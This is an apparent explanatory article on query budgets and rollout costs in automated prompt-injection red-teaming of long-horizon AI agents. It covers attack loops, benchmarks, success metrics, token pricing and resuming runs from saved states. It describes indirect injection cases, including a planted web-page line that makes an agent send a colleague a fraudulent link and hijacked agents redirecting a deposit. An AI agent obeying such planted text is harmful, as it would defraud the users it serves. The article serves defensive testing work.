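# Rollout cost and query budgets in automated red-teaming of long-horizon agents

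## What one attack attempt against an agent involves

Automated red-teaming uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another AI system misbehave. Developers and outside evaluators do it to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they often train the next model on the successful attacks. With a chatbot, a test can be as small as one message and its reply. But many language models now work as agents that read email, edit code, browse the web and act on what they read. Testing an attack on an agent usually means letting the agent carry out a task. A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, often with tens or hundreds of model calls, so a team may be able to run only a few such tests. The query budget is the largest number of tests the team allows itself, and it limits what the search can find.

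### An agent, a web page and some planted text

A language-model agent consists of a model, its tools, its instructions and the software around it. The model only produces text, so it acts by outputting a tool call, which contains the name of a function, such as one that fetches a web page, and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual pattern as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation that repeats until the agent completes the task or meets a stopping condition.

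Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarise an article on a web page and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The first model call produces a request to fetch the page, and the software returns the page's text. The second produces a summary and a request to send it to Alice. After the messaging tool confirms delivery, a third call produces a short closing reply to the user. This sequence is a rollout, which is one run of the agent on a task from the start, or from a saved point partway through, to the end.

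Suppose a stranger has added a line to the page telling the agent to send Alice a link to a fraudulent site. The line reaches the model inside the same tool result as the article. Hofer and colleagues explain that the model's input is one continuous sequence in which only formatting markers separate the system's instructions, the user's request and the tool results. The architecture does not enforce this separation, so the model may follow the planted line as an instruction and send Alice the link.

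This is indirect prompt injection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking, and describes it as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile text to try to override the system developer's instructions.

A scenario is one pairing of a user's task (here, summarise the page and send the summary) with an attacker's goal (get the link to Alice). The injection point is the place in the agent's input where the planted text appears, in this case a spot in the page's text.

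The choice of injection point affects how realistic a test is. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's trained attack model, the attacker can change a single tool result or a set of unprivileged files, but not privileged ones such as the file that holds the user's standing instructions to the agent. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an older benchmark for planting hostile text in the main body of a harmless person's website, since she would have no reason to attack her visitors. It puts the text in an advertising banner instead, which an outsider could plausibly buy.

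### The loop of an automated attempt

In automated red-teaming, the attacker is the model or program that writes candidate attacks, based on some description of the scenario. Test software places a candidate at the injection point and starts the agent. When the agent finishes, a judge, which may be a program or another model, decides whether the attacker's goal was met. The attacker receives the result and writes the next candidate. Testing one candidate with one rollout is called an attempt, or target call.

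*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a version of the example above, using an article that a colleague had posted in a Slack channel. The attacker began with a stock template and then worked through a catalogue of injection techniques, writing one short line for each. The first six rollouts failed. In the seventh, a line styled as an error message got the target, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, to send Alice the link.

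After an attempt, the attacker may receive only a yes or no. Damianakis and Psounis add a diagnosis when the attacker is reworking a failed line of attack. A judge model reads a condensed record of the run, picks a failure mode from a fixed list (for instance, the agent treated the text as data) and explains it in one sentence, without proposing a fix. In Wallace and colleagues' system, the attacker saves its candidate attack in a file and passes the file's location to a tool, which runs the target agent. The tool returns the agent's trajectory, comments from judge models and, often, the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of its output.

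Some candidates never reach the agent. Damianakis and Psounis discard any line that their software cannot parse and do not count it toward the budget. They do count an attempt that fails because of a connection error. These choices are easy to overlook when comparing budgets.

A single attempt is also a noisy measurement, because the same attack text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In its engineering guidance on agent evaluations, Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a "trial" and runs several per task for this reason. Hofer and colleagues ran every finished injection six times.

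### How this differs from testing a chatbot

An attack attempt against a chatbot can take just one prompt and one reply. A judge scores the reply, and the next attempt starts from a blank conversation. An attempt against an agent differs in three ways.

An attempt now takes many model calls to test one piece of text. The example needs three, and a long-horizon task may need hundreds. Improving the attack system itself takes even more, because each trial of a new design means attacking a set of scenarios again. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave this as their reason for designing their attacker by hand instead of having software search through possible designs.

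The agent's changes to its environment, such as sent messages and deleted files, also persist after an attempt, so the tester has to restore the starting state before each new one. If the third attempt puts the fraudulent link in Alice's inbox and nobody removes it, a judge that inspects the inbox after the fourth may wrongly credit the fourth candidate. Resetting a simulated inbox only requires reloading some data, but resetting live services can be slow or impossible.

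Finally, it may not be clear whether an attack worked until the run ends, because an agent that announces a harmful action may still fail to carry it out. During their search, Hofer and colleagues had a judge model score each candidate attack from the agent's first response after the injection, and later compared those scores with what the agent did. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the judge missed none of the attacks that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful had worked. Many of the others failed during execution. Some of the error may come from the judge model, which the researchers describe as poorly calibrated, so the figure does not isolate the effect of judging early.

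Attacks with several stages show the same gap, even when no judge model is used. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks in which the agent first had to retrieve private data and then email it out. An agent built on Claude-2 took the first step in 26.5% of valid cases and completed both in 14.8%. One built on GPT-4 took the first step in 32.7% and completed both in 31.9%. These models are old, but the contrast suggests that no fixed ratio can be used to predict final success from early signs.

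### What the attacker can see and know

With black-box access, the attacker can submit candidates and learn the agent's final output and whether the attack succeeded. With grey-box access, the attacker also sees the agent's output at every step, including the step where the planted text arrives. White-box access adds the model's weights and gradients. Wang and colleagues distinguish black-box from grey-box access in this way, and their system has grey-box access while it builds a library of strategies and black-box access when they test it.

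Other authors use "black-box" more loosely. Damianakis and Psounis apply it to an attacker that reads the visible record of the run, including tool calls and results. Wallace and colleagues apply it to an attacker that often receives token probabilities, which Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) explicitly rule out in *Climbing the Hill*. Two "black-box" results may therefore involve quite different amounts of feedback per attempt. A team testing its own agent will normally have the full record and has little reason to withhold it from the attacker unless it wants to simulate an outside attacker.

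Some studies give the attacker knowledge of the scenario that a real outsider would rarely have. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker both the user's task and the goal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which human contestants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause. Both teams accept that this favours the attacker. Their success rates measure how much weakness remains in a target and are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in the real world.

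### Counting success: ASR@k

The attack success rate at k, or ASR@k, is the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts:

ASR@k = (scenarios broken within the first k attempts) ÷ (all scenarios)

Suppose an attacker gets ten attempts at each of five scenarios. It breaks one scenario on its first attempt, another on its third and another on its seventh, and never breaks the remaining two. ASR@1 is then 20%, ASR@5 is 40% and ASR@10 is 60%. The agent is the same in all three cases, so a success rate is nearly meaningless without k, the number of attempts allowed.

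Yin and colleagues sampled ten candidates for each test case in the AgentDyn benchmark and ran them against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. Of the individual candidates, 18.3% succeeded (their definition of ASR@1), and at least one of the ten succeeded in 45.0% of the cases (ASR@10). If every candidate had had an independent 18.3% chance of success in every case, ASR@10 would have been 1 − (1 − 0.183)^10, or about 87%. The actual figure was lower because the successes were concentrated in some of the cases, while all ten candidates failed in more than half.

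Similar-looking success rates can measure different things. Hofer and colleagues report the share of scenarios broken in at least one of four separate searches. Each search may test many candidates, so this is not a success rate for k = 4 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, not by scenarios. Their contestants could run an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After duplicates were removed, there were 271,588 runs, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per run or 12.8% per submission. The per-run rate is the relevant one for budgeting, because the agent had to run whether or not the contestant submitted the result.

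### Four benchmarks

Much of the published evidence on automated injection attacks comes from a handful of public test sets, and four of them recur below.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The agent calls tools that read and change this simulated world, and attack text fills placeholders in data that the agent will retrieve. A program then checks the state of the world to see whether the attack achieved its goal. The benchmark doesn't use a model as the judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

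The AgentDyn benchmark covers shopping, GitHub and daily life. *PI-Hunter* (2026), which tests on both AgentDyn and AgentDojo, describes AgentDyn as an extension of the AgentDojo framework. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because an agent can plan most AgentDojo tasks in full from the user's request. By their count, only 6 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks require replanning. Every AgentDyn task requires it, and each also includes harmless third-party instructions that the agent has to follow to finish the task.

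InjecAgent is the simplest of the four and has no working environment. Each test starts with the poisoned result of a tool call that the agent is assumed to have already made correctly. Success depends on the agent's next tool call or, for data theft, its next two, with GPT-4 generating fake stolen data between them.

IPI Arena grew out of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. It has 18 scenarios for tool-using agents, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario starts with a pre-written conversation that contains one injection point, and the agent then acts for a single turn. In most scenarios, an attack has to pass two tests. A program checks for the harmful tool call, and a judge model scores the agent's final reply, mainly on whether it hides from the user what happened. An attack therefore fails if the agent makes the harmful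 call but tells the user about it, which makes this rule stricter on attackers than AgentDojo's.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | What decides success | Length of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 629 in the first version, 949 in version 1.2.2 | Program that inspects the environment's state | 3.49 steps on average |
| AgentDyn | 560, from 60 user tasks and 28 attacker goals | Programmed checks in the AgentDojo framework | 7.10 steps on average |
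| InjecAgent | 1,054, from 17 user tasks and 62 attacker goals | The agent's next one or two tool calls | 1 step |
| IPI Arena | 41 | Program for the tool call, usually with a model judge for the reply | One agent turn, sometimes with several tool calls |

The averages for the first three benchmarks come from Li and colleagues. Individual tasks can be longer, up to 18 tool calls in AgentDojo, but none of the four benchmarks comes near the hundreds of model calls that a long-horizon task can take. Length also seems to affect the results. In Li and colleagues' AgentDyn runs, an undefended GPT-4o under attack completed all of the two-step tasks but only 23.6% of those longer than ten steps, and attacks succeeded most often at around six steps. These results cover only one older model and one stock attack, so they don't establish how success rates generally vary with length, but they do make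 it risky to assume that a rate measured on a three-step task will hold for a fifty-step one.

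## Pricing an attempt and a finding

A query budget usually starts as a sum of money or a deadline, and the money or time each attempt takes determines how many attempts it allows. An attempt can cost a few cents on the short benchmark tasks behind most published results, while runs of about 190 steps on a test desktop have averaged $76 each. The price of a finding, meaning a confirmed successful attack, also depends on how many attempts fail for each one that works.

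### The parts of the bill

The cost of an attempt, c, has five parts:

c = target + attacker + judge + environment + F/N

Here F is any one-time cost, such as training an attacker or building a test environment, and N is the number of attempts that share it. A one-time cost of $150 adds $1.50 to each of 100 attempts, but only 15 cents to each of 1,000.

The first three parts are mainly charges for running language models. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters in English, with separate prices for input (everything the model reads) and output (everything it writes). *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of agent design and evaluation, gives the usual formula for the cost of a run as input tokens times the input price, plus output tokens times the output price. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long agent tasks, at $4 per million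 input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

The environment is often cheap to run. Anthropic charges $0.05 per hour for a container that runs code, after a free monthly allowance, and $10 per 1,000 web searches. The environment costs more when a language model simulates the tools. In the AutoPI experiments, Damianakis and Psounis counted about 500 generated tokens per attempt on AgentDojo, where ordinary programs run the tools. They counted about 1,500 on IPI Arena, including tokens from the model calls that simulated tools and judged results. The tasks also differ, so simulation and judging may not explain the whole increase.

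Elapsed time also limits the number of attempts. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) timed 1,038 browser runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median run took 189 seconds, the mean was 240 and the slowest tenth took more than 515, mostly because of waiting for the model provider. An attacker that reads each result before writing the next candidate has to wait for every run to end, so 100 attempts at one scenario would take almost seven hours at the mean run time. A team can attack many scenarios in parallel, but each one would still take that long.

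### Why long tasks cost more than in proportion

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so the agent's software normally sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose the starting prompt has s tokens and each step adds t tokens of model output and tool results. The first call reads s tokens, the second s + t, the third s + 2t, and the nth s + (n − 1)t. Adding these up gives the total input for n steps:

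total input = n·s + t·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With s = 5,000 and t = 1,500, a 10-step run uses 117,500 input tokens and a 100-step run uses 7,925,000, or 67 times as many. Reread history makes up 57% of the input in the 10-step run and 94% in the 100-step run.

These values are low for an agent that browses the web. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a large documentation page 25,000, and its standard set of browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request before the agent has read anything. Measured totals are similar to or higher than the total in the 100-step example. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tests new software for running agents on long tasks, reports that the model Qwen 3.7-Plus averaged 10.7 million tokens per task with ordinary agent software and 34.3 million with the new software.

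The total also depends on when the agent reads the text. If it opens a 25,000-token page at step 10 of 100, the page is included in the input for the 90 remaining calls, adding 2.25 million tokens. Opening the same page at step 99 adds 25,000. Software that summarises or drops old material slows this growth, so the formula best describes the cost of an agent that keeps its full history.

### What prompt caching changes

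With prompt caching, the provider stores its processed copy of the history and charges less to reuse it when the next call begins with the same text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reuse it, which is a twentieth of the normal input price. Over n steps, the agent stores s + t(n − 1) tokens once each and reads the remaining (n − 1)s + t(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 input tokens from the cache.

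The table applies these prices to the example and assumes that the model writes 500 of the 1,500 tokens added at each step.

| | 10 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 117,500 | 7,925,000 | 68,775,000 |
| Input cost without caching | $0.47 | $31.70 | $275.10 |
| Input cost with caching | $0.11 | $2.32 | $15.93 |
| Output cost | $0.10 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Total with caching | $0.21 | $3.32 | $18.93 |

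Caching cuts the input cost of the 100-step run by a factor of almost 14, but cost still grows faster than run length because the number of cached tokens grows with the square of the number of steps. The 100-step run costs 16 times as much as the 10-step run, and a 300-step run costs almost six times as much as the 100-step run.

The discount for cached input varies considerably between models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 for input and $40 for output, twice the Opus 5.5 prices, but cached input costs $0.20 on both. If Anthropic's usual storage charge of 1.25 times the input price applies, the 100-step run costs $5.09 on Fable 5.2, about one and a half times the Opus price. *TraceBench* (2026), which evaluates how well agents trace faults in time-series data, lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price for two slightly older models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,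 and at about a fifth for MiniMax M2.7. On MiniMax, caching would therefore cut the input cost of the 100-step run by a factor of less than five.

A planner should also check that the cache won't expire during the run. If a tool takes more than five minutes to return near the end of the 100-step run, the software has to store the whole history again, and the input for the next model call costs about $0.77 instead of $0.04. For such cases, Anthropic offers one-hour storage at twice the input price.

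Its half-price batch service is less useful for rollouts, because it processes requests with a delay and each step of an agent's run can't start until the previous one finishes. Batching works well for judging finished runs, as long as the attacker doesn't need the verdict before its next attempt.

### Measured prices on short tasks

Damianakis and Psounis measured the cost per attempt of four attack methods on their own hardware, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target on AgentDojo. In AutoPI, a model writes one short line per attempt. Climbing the Hill, by Yin and colleagues, uses a small attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. In AutoDojo, a language model improves the attack text in a loop. PIMiner, by Wang and colleagues, gives an attacker agent a library of strategies and the history of its earlier attempts.

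| Method | Generated tokens per attempt | GPU-seconds of work | GPU-seconds with idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, catalogue search | about 500 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Climbing the Hill | about 1,500 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| AutoDojo | 2,300 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| PIMiner | about 11,500 | 14.4 | 29 |

The third column converts generated tokens at 800 per GPU-second, which is within the range the busy servers reached. The column excludes input tokens and any training before the attack. The values for Climbing the Hill and PIMiner are partly estimates. A team that rents its own GPUs also pays for idle time, so the last column is closer to its bill.

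The target agent runs once whichever method attacks it, so it uses about the same number of tokens each time. AutoPI uses about 500 tokens in total, including that run, so the target accounts for very little of PIMiner's 11,500. Most of the rest is text the attacker generates.

This difference would matter much less on long tasks. The 100-step run in the example generates 50,000 tokens, which takes about 63 GPU-seconds at the same conversion rate. If the attackers' own work stayed the same, an attempt would take about 63 GPU-seconds with AutoPI and 76 with PIMiner. This estimate ignores the target's input and the longer records that PIMiner's attacker would have to read. PIMiner would then use about a fifth more GPU time per attempt than AutoPI, whereas on AgentDojo it uses 24 times as much. Rankings of attack methods at equal compute, which a later section covers, therefore depend on task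 length.

Wang and colleagues also estimate in dollars what it cost PIMiner to build its strategy library.

| Part | Input tokens (millions) | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 78.0 | 1.60 | $115 |
| Choosing strategies for each scenario | 0.8 | 0.08 | $7 |
| Updating the library | 0.48 | 0.12 | $5 |
| Target models | 7.9 | 0.65 | $20 |

The attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, accounts for almost four fifths of the $147 total, even though about 80% of its input came from the cache. The work tested four target models on 20 scenarios from each of two benchmarks, with up to ten attempts per scenario, or at most 1,600 attempts in all. The attacker therefore cost at least 7 cents per attempt and the target at least 1.25 cents.

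The researchers put their out-of-pocket cost at about $20, because a flat-rate subscription covered everything except the target. Subscriptions can hide much of the real cost. *FutureSim* (2026), which has agents work through a long replay of world events, ran its most expensive models on plans costing roughly $220 a month and estimates that paying by the token could have cost about ten times more. Anyone who budgets from such figures should first convert them to per-token prices.

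With chat models, judging can be the largest expense. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite an attack program, testing each version on chat models. Two campaigns cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending, because the target wrote one reply per attempt while three judge models each read the whole exchange. Judging can cost less, as in FutureSim, which used a cheap model to match answers at less than half a cent per query.

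The first AutoRISE campaign, against four moderately robust models, produced 579 successes for $41.07, or 7 cents each. The second, against two better-defended models, produced 258 for $74.78, or 29 cents each. These counts include repeats of the same technique. Two techniques accounted for 97% of the second campaign's successes, so it cost about $37 per technique.

For a long agent task, the cost of judging depends on how much of the record the judge reads. Checking the final state with a program costs almost nothing. If three Opus 5.5 judges each read the full 155,000-token record of the 100-step run without caching, they add $1.86 to the $3.32 cost of running the target. Giving the judge a condensed record, as AutoPI does, avoids most of this added cost.

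### Measured prices of long runs

The best cost data for long runs come from capability evaluations, in which nobody attacks the agent. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The table shows average costs per run, including one result from *StateAct* (2026), which tested different agent software on the same tasks.

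| Source | Target model | Cost per run | Model calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8, one action per call | $76.1 | 191 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per call | $72.4 | 103 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.7, one action per call | $35.8 | 318 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5, several actions per call | $25.5 | 95 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | MiniMax M3, one action per call | $2.4 | 327 |
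| *StateAct* | Claude Opus 4.8 | $7.8 | about 155 |

A budget of $5,000 would buy about 2,080 runs of the cheapest agent here or 66 of the most expensive. The number of calls does not predict the price well. Letting Opus 4.8 take several actions per call cut its calls by almost half but reduced its cost only slightly, and MiniMax M3 made the most calls but cost the least.

StateAct's software cut the cost of running Opus 4.8 by a factor of about nine and also completed more tasks. A red team can't adopt it just to save money, because the software is part of the target agent, and an attack that fails under StateAct might work under the software that users run. Only a developer willing to ship StateAct's software can get the saving.

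Research and coding tasks span a similar range of costs. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research and development tasks, reports average costs per task of $89.9 for Claude Opus 4.7, $16.5 for GPT-5.5 and $3.9 for LongCat-2.0. These figures assume full price for all input, so bills with caching would be lower.

Evaluators also need longer tasks as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates of how long AI agents can work took human contractors eight hours or less, and gives this as a reason to build new ones. Red teams that want to test agents' new capabilities will face the same growth in cost.

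None of these runs involved an attack. An injection may end a run early or send the agent on a long detour, so a planner should measure the cost of a handful of attacked runs before setting the budget. The average cost matters more than the median because a few very long runs can use much of the budget.

### From attempts to findings

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and costs c, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the expected cost per success is c/p. For example, if one attempt in 30 works and each costs $3.32, a success costs about $100 on average.

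A cap on attempts does not change the average number of attempts per success when every scenario is equally hard. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each scenario gets at most k attempts, the chance of breaking a scenario is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the search stops at the first success, the expected number of attempts per scenario is that chance divided by p. Dividing expected attempts by expected successes therefore gives 1/p for any k.

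For example, take 100 scenarios with p = 1/30. A cap of 10 leads to about 863 attempts and 29 broken scenarios, for about $2,900. A cap of 50 leads to about 2,450 attempts and 82 broken scenarios, for about $8,100. The larger cap breaks almost three times as many scenarios, still at about $100 each. In practice, some scenarios are much harder than others, and a later section explains how that changes the choice of cap.

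Human attackers' success rates give a rough value for p. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long public competition on the Gray Swan platform against agents built on 22 models. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts and caused over 60,000 policy violations, or about one for every 30 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found a 3.2% success rate per run in the later IPI Arena competition, or about 31 attempts per success. This varied widely by target, from about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro to about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. The counts from both competitions include repeats of the same technique.

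In the IPI Arena competition, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, as a constant p would produce. This is weak support for using a constant p in any one scenario, because the totals pool many scenarios and contestants, and contestants could keep attacking a scenario after breaking it. The $40,000 prize pool comes to less than $5 per success, excluding the cost of running the models and most of the value of the contestants' time.

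At 30 attempts per success, the target alone would cost about $6 per success for the 10-step run, $100 for the 100-step run and $570 for the 300-step run. At the $72.4 average for Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, a success would cost about $2,200. The success rate assumed here comes from older models and, for IPI Arena, from scenarios where the agent acts for a single turn. Nobody has shown that it holds for long tasks.

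Automated searches can need far more attempts, especially against robust targets. In its full search of AgentDojo, AutoPI made about 305,400 attempts against Qwen3.6-35B and broke 42.9% of the scenarios, or about 750 attempts per broken scenario. Damianakis and Psounis used 44,500 attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5 to break 6 of 97 scenarios, or about 7,400 attempts each. At $3.32 per attempt, each of those 6 would cost almost $25,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones, because AutoPI stops at its first success in a scenario, while contestants could score repeatedly in an easy one. Most of AutoPI's attempts against Haiku went to scenarios that it never broke.

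Confirming a success adds a further cost. Suppose a team reruns each apparent success m times and a share q of them pass its test. The cost per confirmed finding is then:

(c/p + m·c)/q

Rerunning an attack costs little compared with the search, but a low pass rate raises the cost of each finding. When Gautam and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their second campaign, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. With one rerun per success and a 29% pass rate, the example's $100 per success becomes $355 per confirmed finding. A strict test also discards some real weaknesses, since an attack that works three times in ten is still dangerous if an attacker can try it repeatedly. The team should therefore choose its confirmation rule before setting the budget.

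## Running only the part of the task that the attack can change

Until the agent reads the planted text, nothing it does depends on the attack. A team that runs the whole task for every candidate attack therefore repeats the same opening steps each time. It can instead save the run when the agent reaches the injection point and start every attempt from there. The later the injection comes, the more steps this skips, but some kinds of attack can't be tested this way.

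### Saving and resuming a run

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the task once without an attack, until the agent requests the content that will carry the injection.
2. Before delivering that content, save the conversation and the state of the environment.
3. Insert a candidate attack into the content and let the agent continue to the end.
4. Record the outcome, restore the saved state and repeat with the next candidate.

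OpenAI's GPT-Red works in much this way. Wallace and colleagues take an ordinary agent task and choose a goal for the attacker and an insertion point, typically a tool call. During the target's rollout, their software interrupts that call and lets the attacker edit a designated region, such as the body of an email or part of a web page. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original tool result. It tries candidates against the target and then submits a final attack. The software discards the trial runs and checks that the attack is legitimate. It can reject an attack that is too long, for example, or that doesn't match the tool's normal output format. If the attack passes, the software inserts it and resumes the target from that point.

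The candidate should also go into the environment itself. If the agent reopens the page ten steps later and the planted text is gone, the attack may fail for a reason no real attacker would face. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing agents that operate a computer, writes the injection into the database behind a test website, so it stays there for the whole run.

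### Savings in a 40-step task

Suppose a 40-step task has the token figures from the previous section, with a starting prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,500 more at each step, 500 of them written by the model. If the 25th tool result contains the injection, a resumed run skips the first 25 model calls and makes only the last 15.

A whole run uses 1,370,000 input tokens, 575,000 of them in the first 25 calls. Resuming therefore skips 62.5% of the steps but only 42% of the input tokens, because later calls include a longer history. Resuming would skip 3% of the input tokens if the injection were in the 5th tool result and 91% if it were in the 38th.

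The table gives the cost of running the target at Claude Opus 5.5 prices.

| | Whole run | Resumed run | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 40 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Input tokens | 1,370,000 | 795,000 | 42% |
| Cost without caching | $5.88 | $3.33 | 43% |
| Cost with caching, shared history still stored | $0.98 | $0.42 | 57% |
| Cost with caching, shared history expired | $0.98 | $0.61 | 37% |

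With caching, most of a whole run's cost comes from storing new text and generating output. A resumed run avoids both for the first 25 steps, as long as the provider still holds the shared history. One hundred attempts would cost about $43, including the initial clean run, compared with $98 for 100 whole runs. Whole runs can't share much of their cached history because the model words its steps slightly differently each time. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) gives this as one reason to branch from a saved conversation.

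If the shared history expires between attempts, storing it again adds about $0.20. Anthropic's one-hour storage would cost about $0.12 more than five-minute storage for this history, so it saves money if it prevents even one expiry. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI stores text for 30 minutes by default, or for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. The longer option suits campaigns where people review results between attempts.

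The discount may not appear automatically. In a test posted on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a user sent requests that shared almost 3,900 opening tokens but ended differently, and the later ones got no cached tokens. Resumed attempts have the same form, so a tester should mark the end of the shared history as a caching point, where the provider allows it, and check the number of cached tokens reported with each response.

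### What has to be saved

The conversation is the easiest part of a task's state to save. Nakash and colleagues, who test customer-service agents, also save the agent's internal notes, the database behind its tools, the simulated user's state and the random seed. One test program holds all of this and can write it to a file. An agent working on a full computer also changes files, browser sessions and running programs.

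These parts have to match each other. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that if a tester restores only the files, running programs still remember contents that no longer exist, and if the tester restores only the programs, they work on files that have since changed. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a similar problem with databases, where a copied program is still connected to the original database, so updates from one branch leak into the others.

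Repeating the agent's earlier actions is a poor substitute for saving the state. *BunshinRL* (2026), which copies whole workspaces for training agents, warns that replayed actions may produce different results because of timing, background activity or changed responses from remote services. Replay is also slow. Dong and colleagues measured 14.2 seconds per restore when they copied the files, restarted the agent and replayed its actions. Two existing sandbox systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, restored a saved state in 0.42 and 0.64 seconds. DeltaBox took about 2 milliseconds. That speed helps a search that backtracks after almost every action, but it saves little for a red team that restores once per attempt when each run lasts several minutes.

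Testers also have to decide how to handle the clock when they resume a saved run. If they resume it a week later, login sessions may have expired, and a meeting that the saved conversation describes as "tomorrow" may be in the past. Testers can set the environment's clock back, but only for software they control.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for training agents from branched runs, formally assumes that what happens next has the same probabilities after a restore as in the original state. Red teams need this to hold too, and can check it roughly by resuming the clean run several times without an attack. If the agent meets errors that don't occur in uninterrupted runs, the saved state is incomplete.

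### Services that cannot be restored

A tester can save and restore the state of a machine it controls, but an outside email or calendar service may offer no way to return to an earlier state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works around this with compensating actions. Its software saves the old values before the agent changes a database record. To return to an earlier state, it undoes the changes, starting with the most recent. Saving and restoring state added only 1% to 3% to completion time in tests on system and database administration. However, the prototype for remote services covers only database operations.

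Their software refuses any remote request that it can't reverse. That is sensible for protecting a user, but it could spoil a security test. If the attacker's goal is to send an email, which can't be reversed, the software would block the email and the judge would record a failed attack. Compensation also doesn't allow parallel attempts on the same service, since one attempt's changes would be visible to the others. Guo and colleagues therefore cut a copied environment off from any service that can't create separate branches of its data. Such services are usually replaced with simulations, which the next section covers.

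### Running copies in parallel

A team can start many attempts at once from a saved state. Dong and colleagues launched up to 64 copies from one state, taking no more than about 5 milliseconds per copy. Parallel attempts finish sooner but usually use more compute per success, because some are still running when one succeeds.

At the previous section's rate of one success per 30 attempts, running ten attempts at a time takes 3.5 rounds on average to get a success, or about 35 attempts. The team runs about 16% more attempts than it would one at a time, but waits for 3.5 rounds instead of 30 runs, although each round lasts as long as its slowest run.

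This calculation leaves out what the attacker learns from each result. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that refined its attacks one after another succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, especially when there were many attempts. They tested direct prompt injection, not long agent tasks. A reasonable compromise is to run a small batch of attacks, show the attacker all the results, and then have it write the next batch.

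### Ending a rollout early

A run can also stop before the agent finishes. Stopping the resumed run in the example after 5 of its 15 calls would cut its cost from $0.42 to $0.13.

Success is easier to determine than failure. If the attacker only needs the agent to send a certain message, a program can end the run as soon as the message is sent. This doesn't work under IPI Arena's usual rule, which also depends on what the agent tells the user at the end. An attempt doesn't establish success, since Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92.5% of their test cases but completed it in only 66.2%. A refusal doesn't establish failure either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused. The judge should therefore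 check the environment before it ends a run.

It is harder to confirm that an attack has failed, because the planted text stays in the agent's history and can take effect many steps later. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent first replaces the user's emergency contact with the attacker and later sends a deposit to "the emergency contact". A tester who stopped the run between those steps would record no theft.

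In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on past agent runs to predict whether a new agent would complete its task. Stopping runs based on these predictions saved 13% to 26% of steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. Predictions of failure were generally more reliable than predictions of success.

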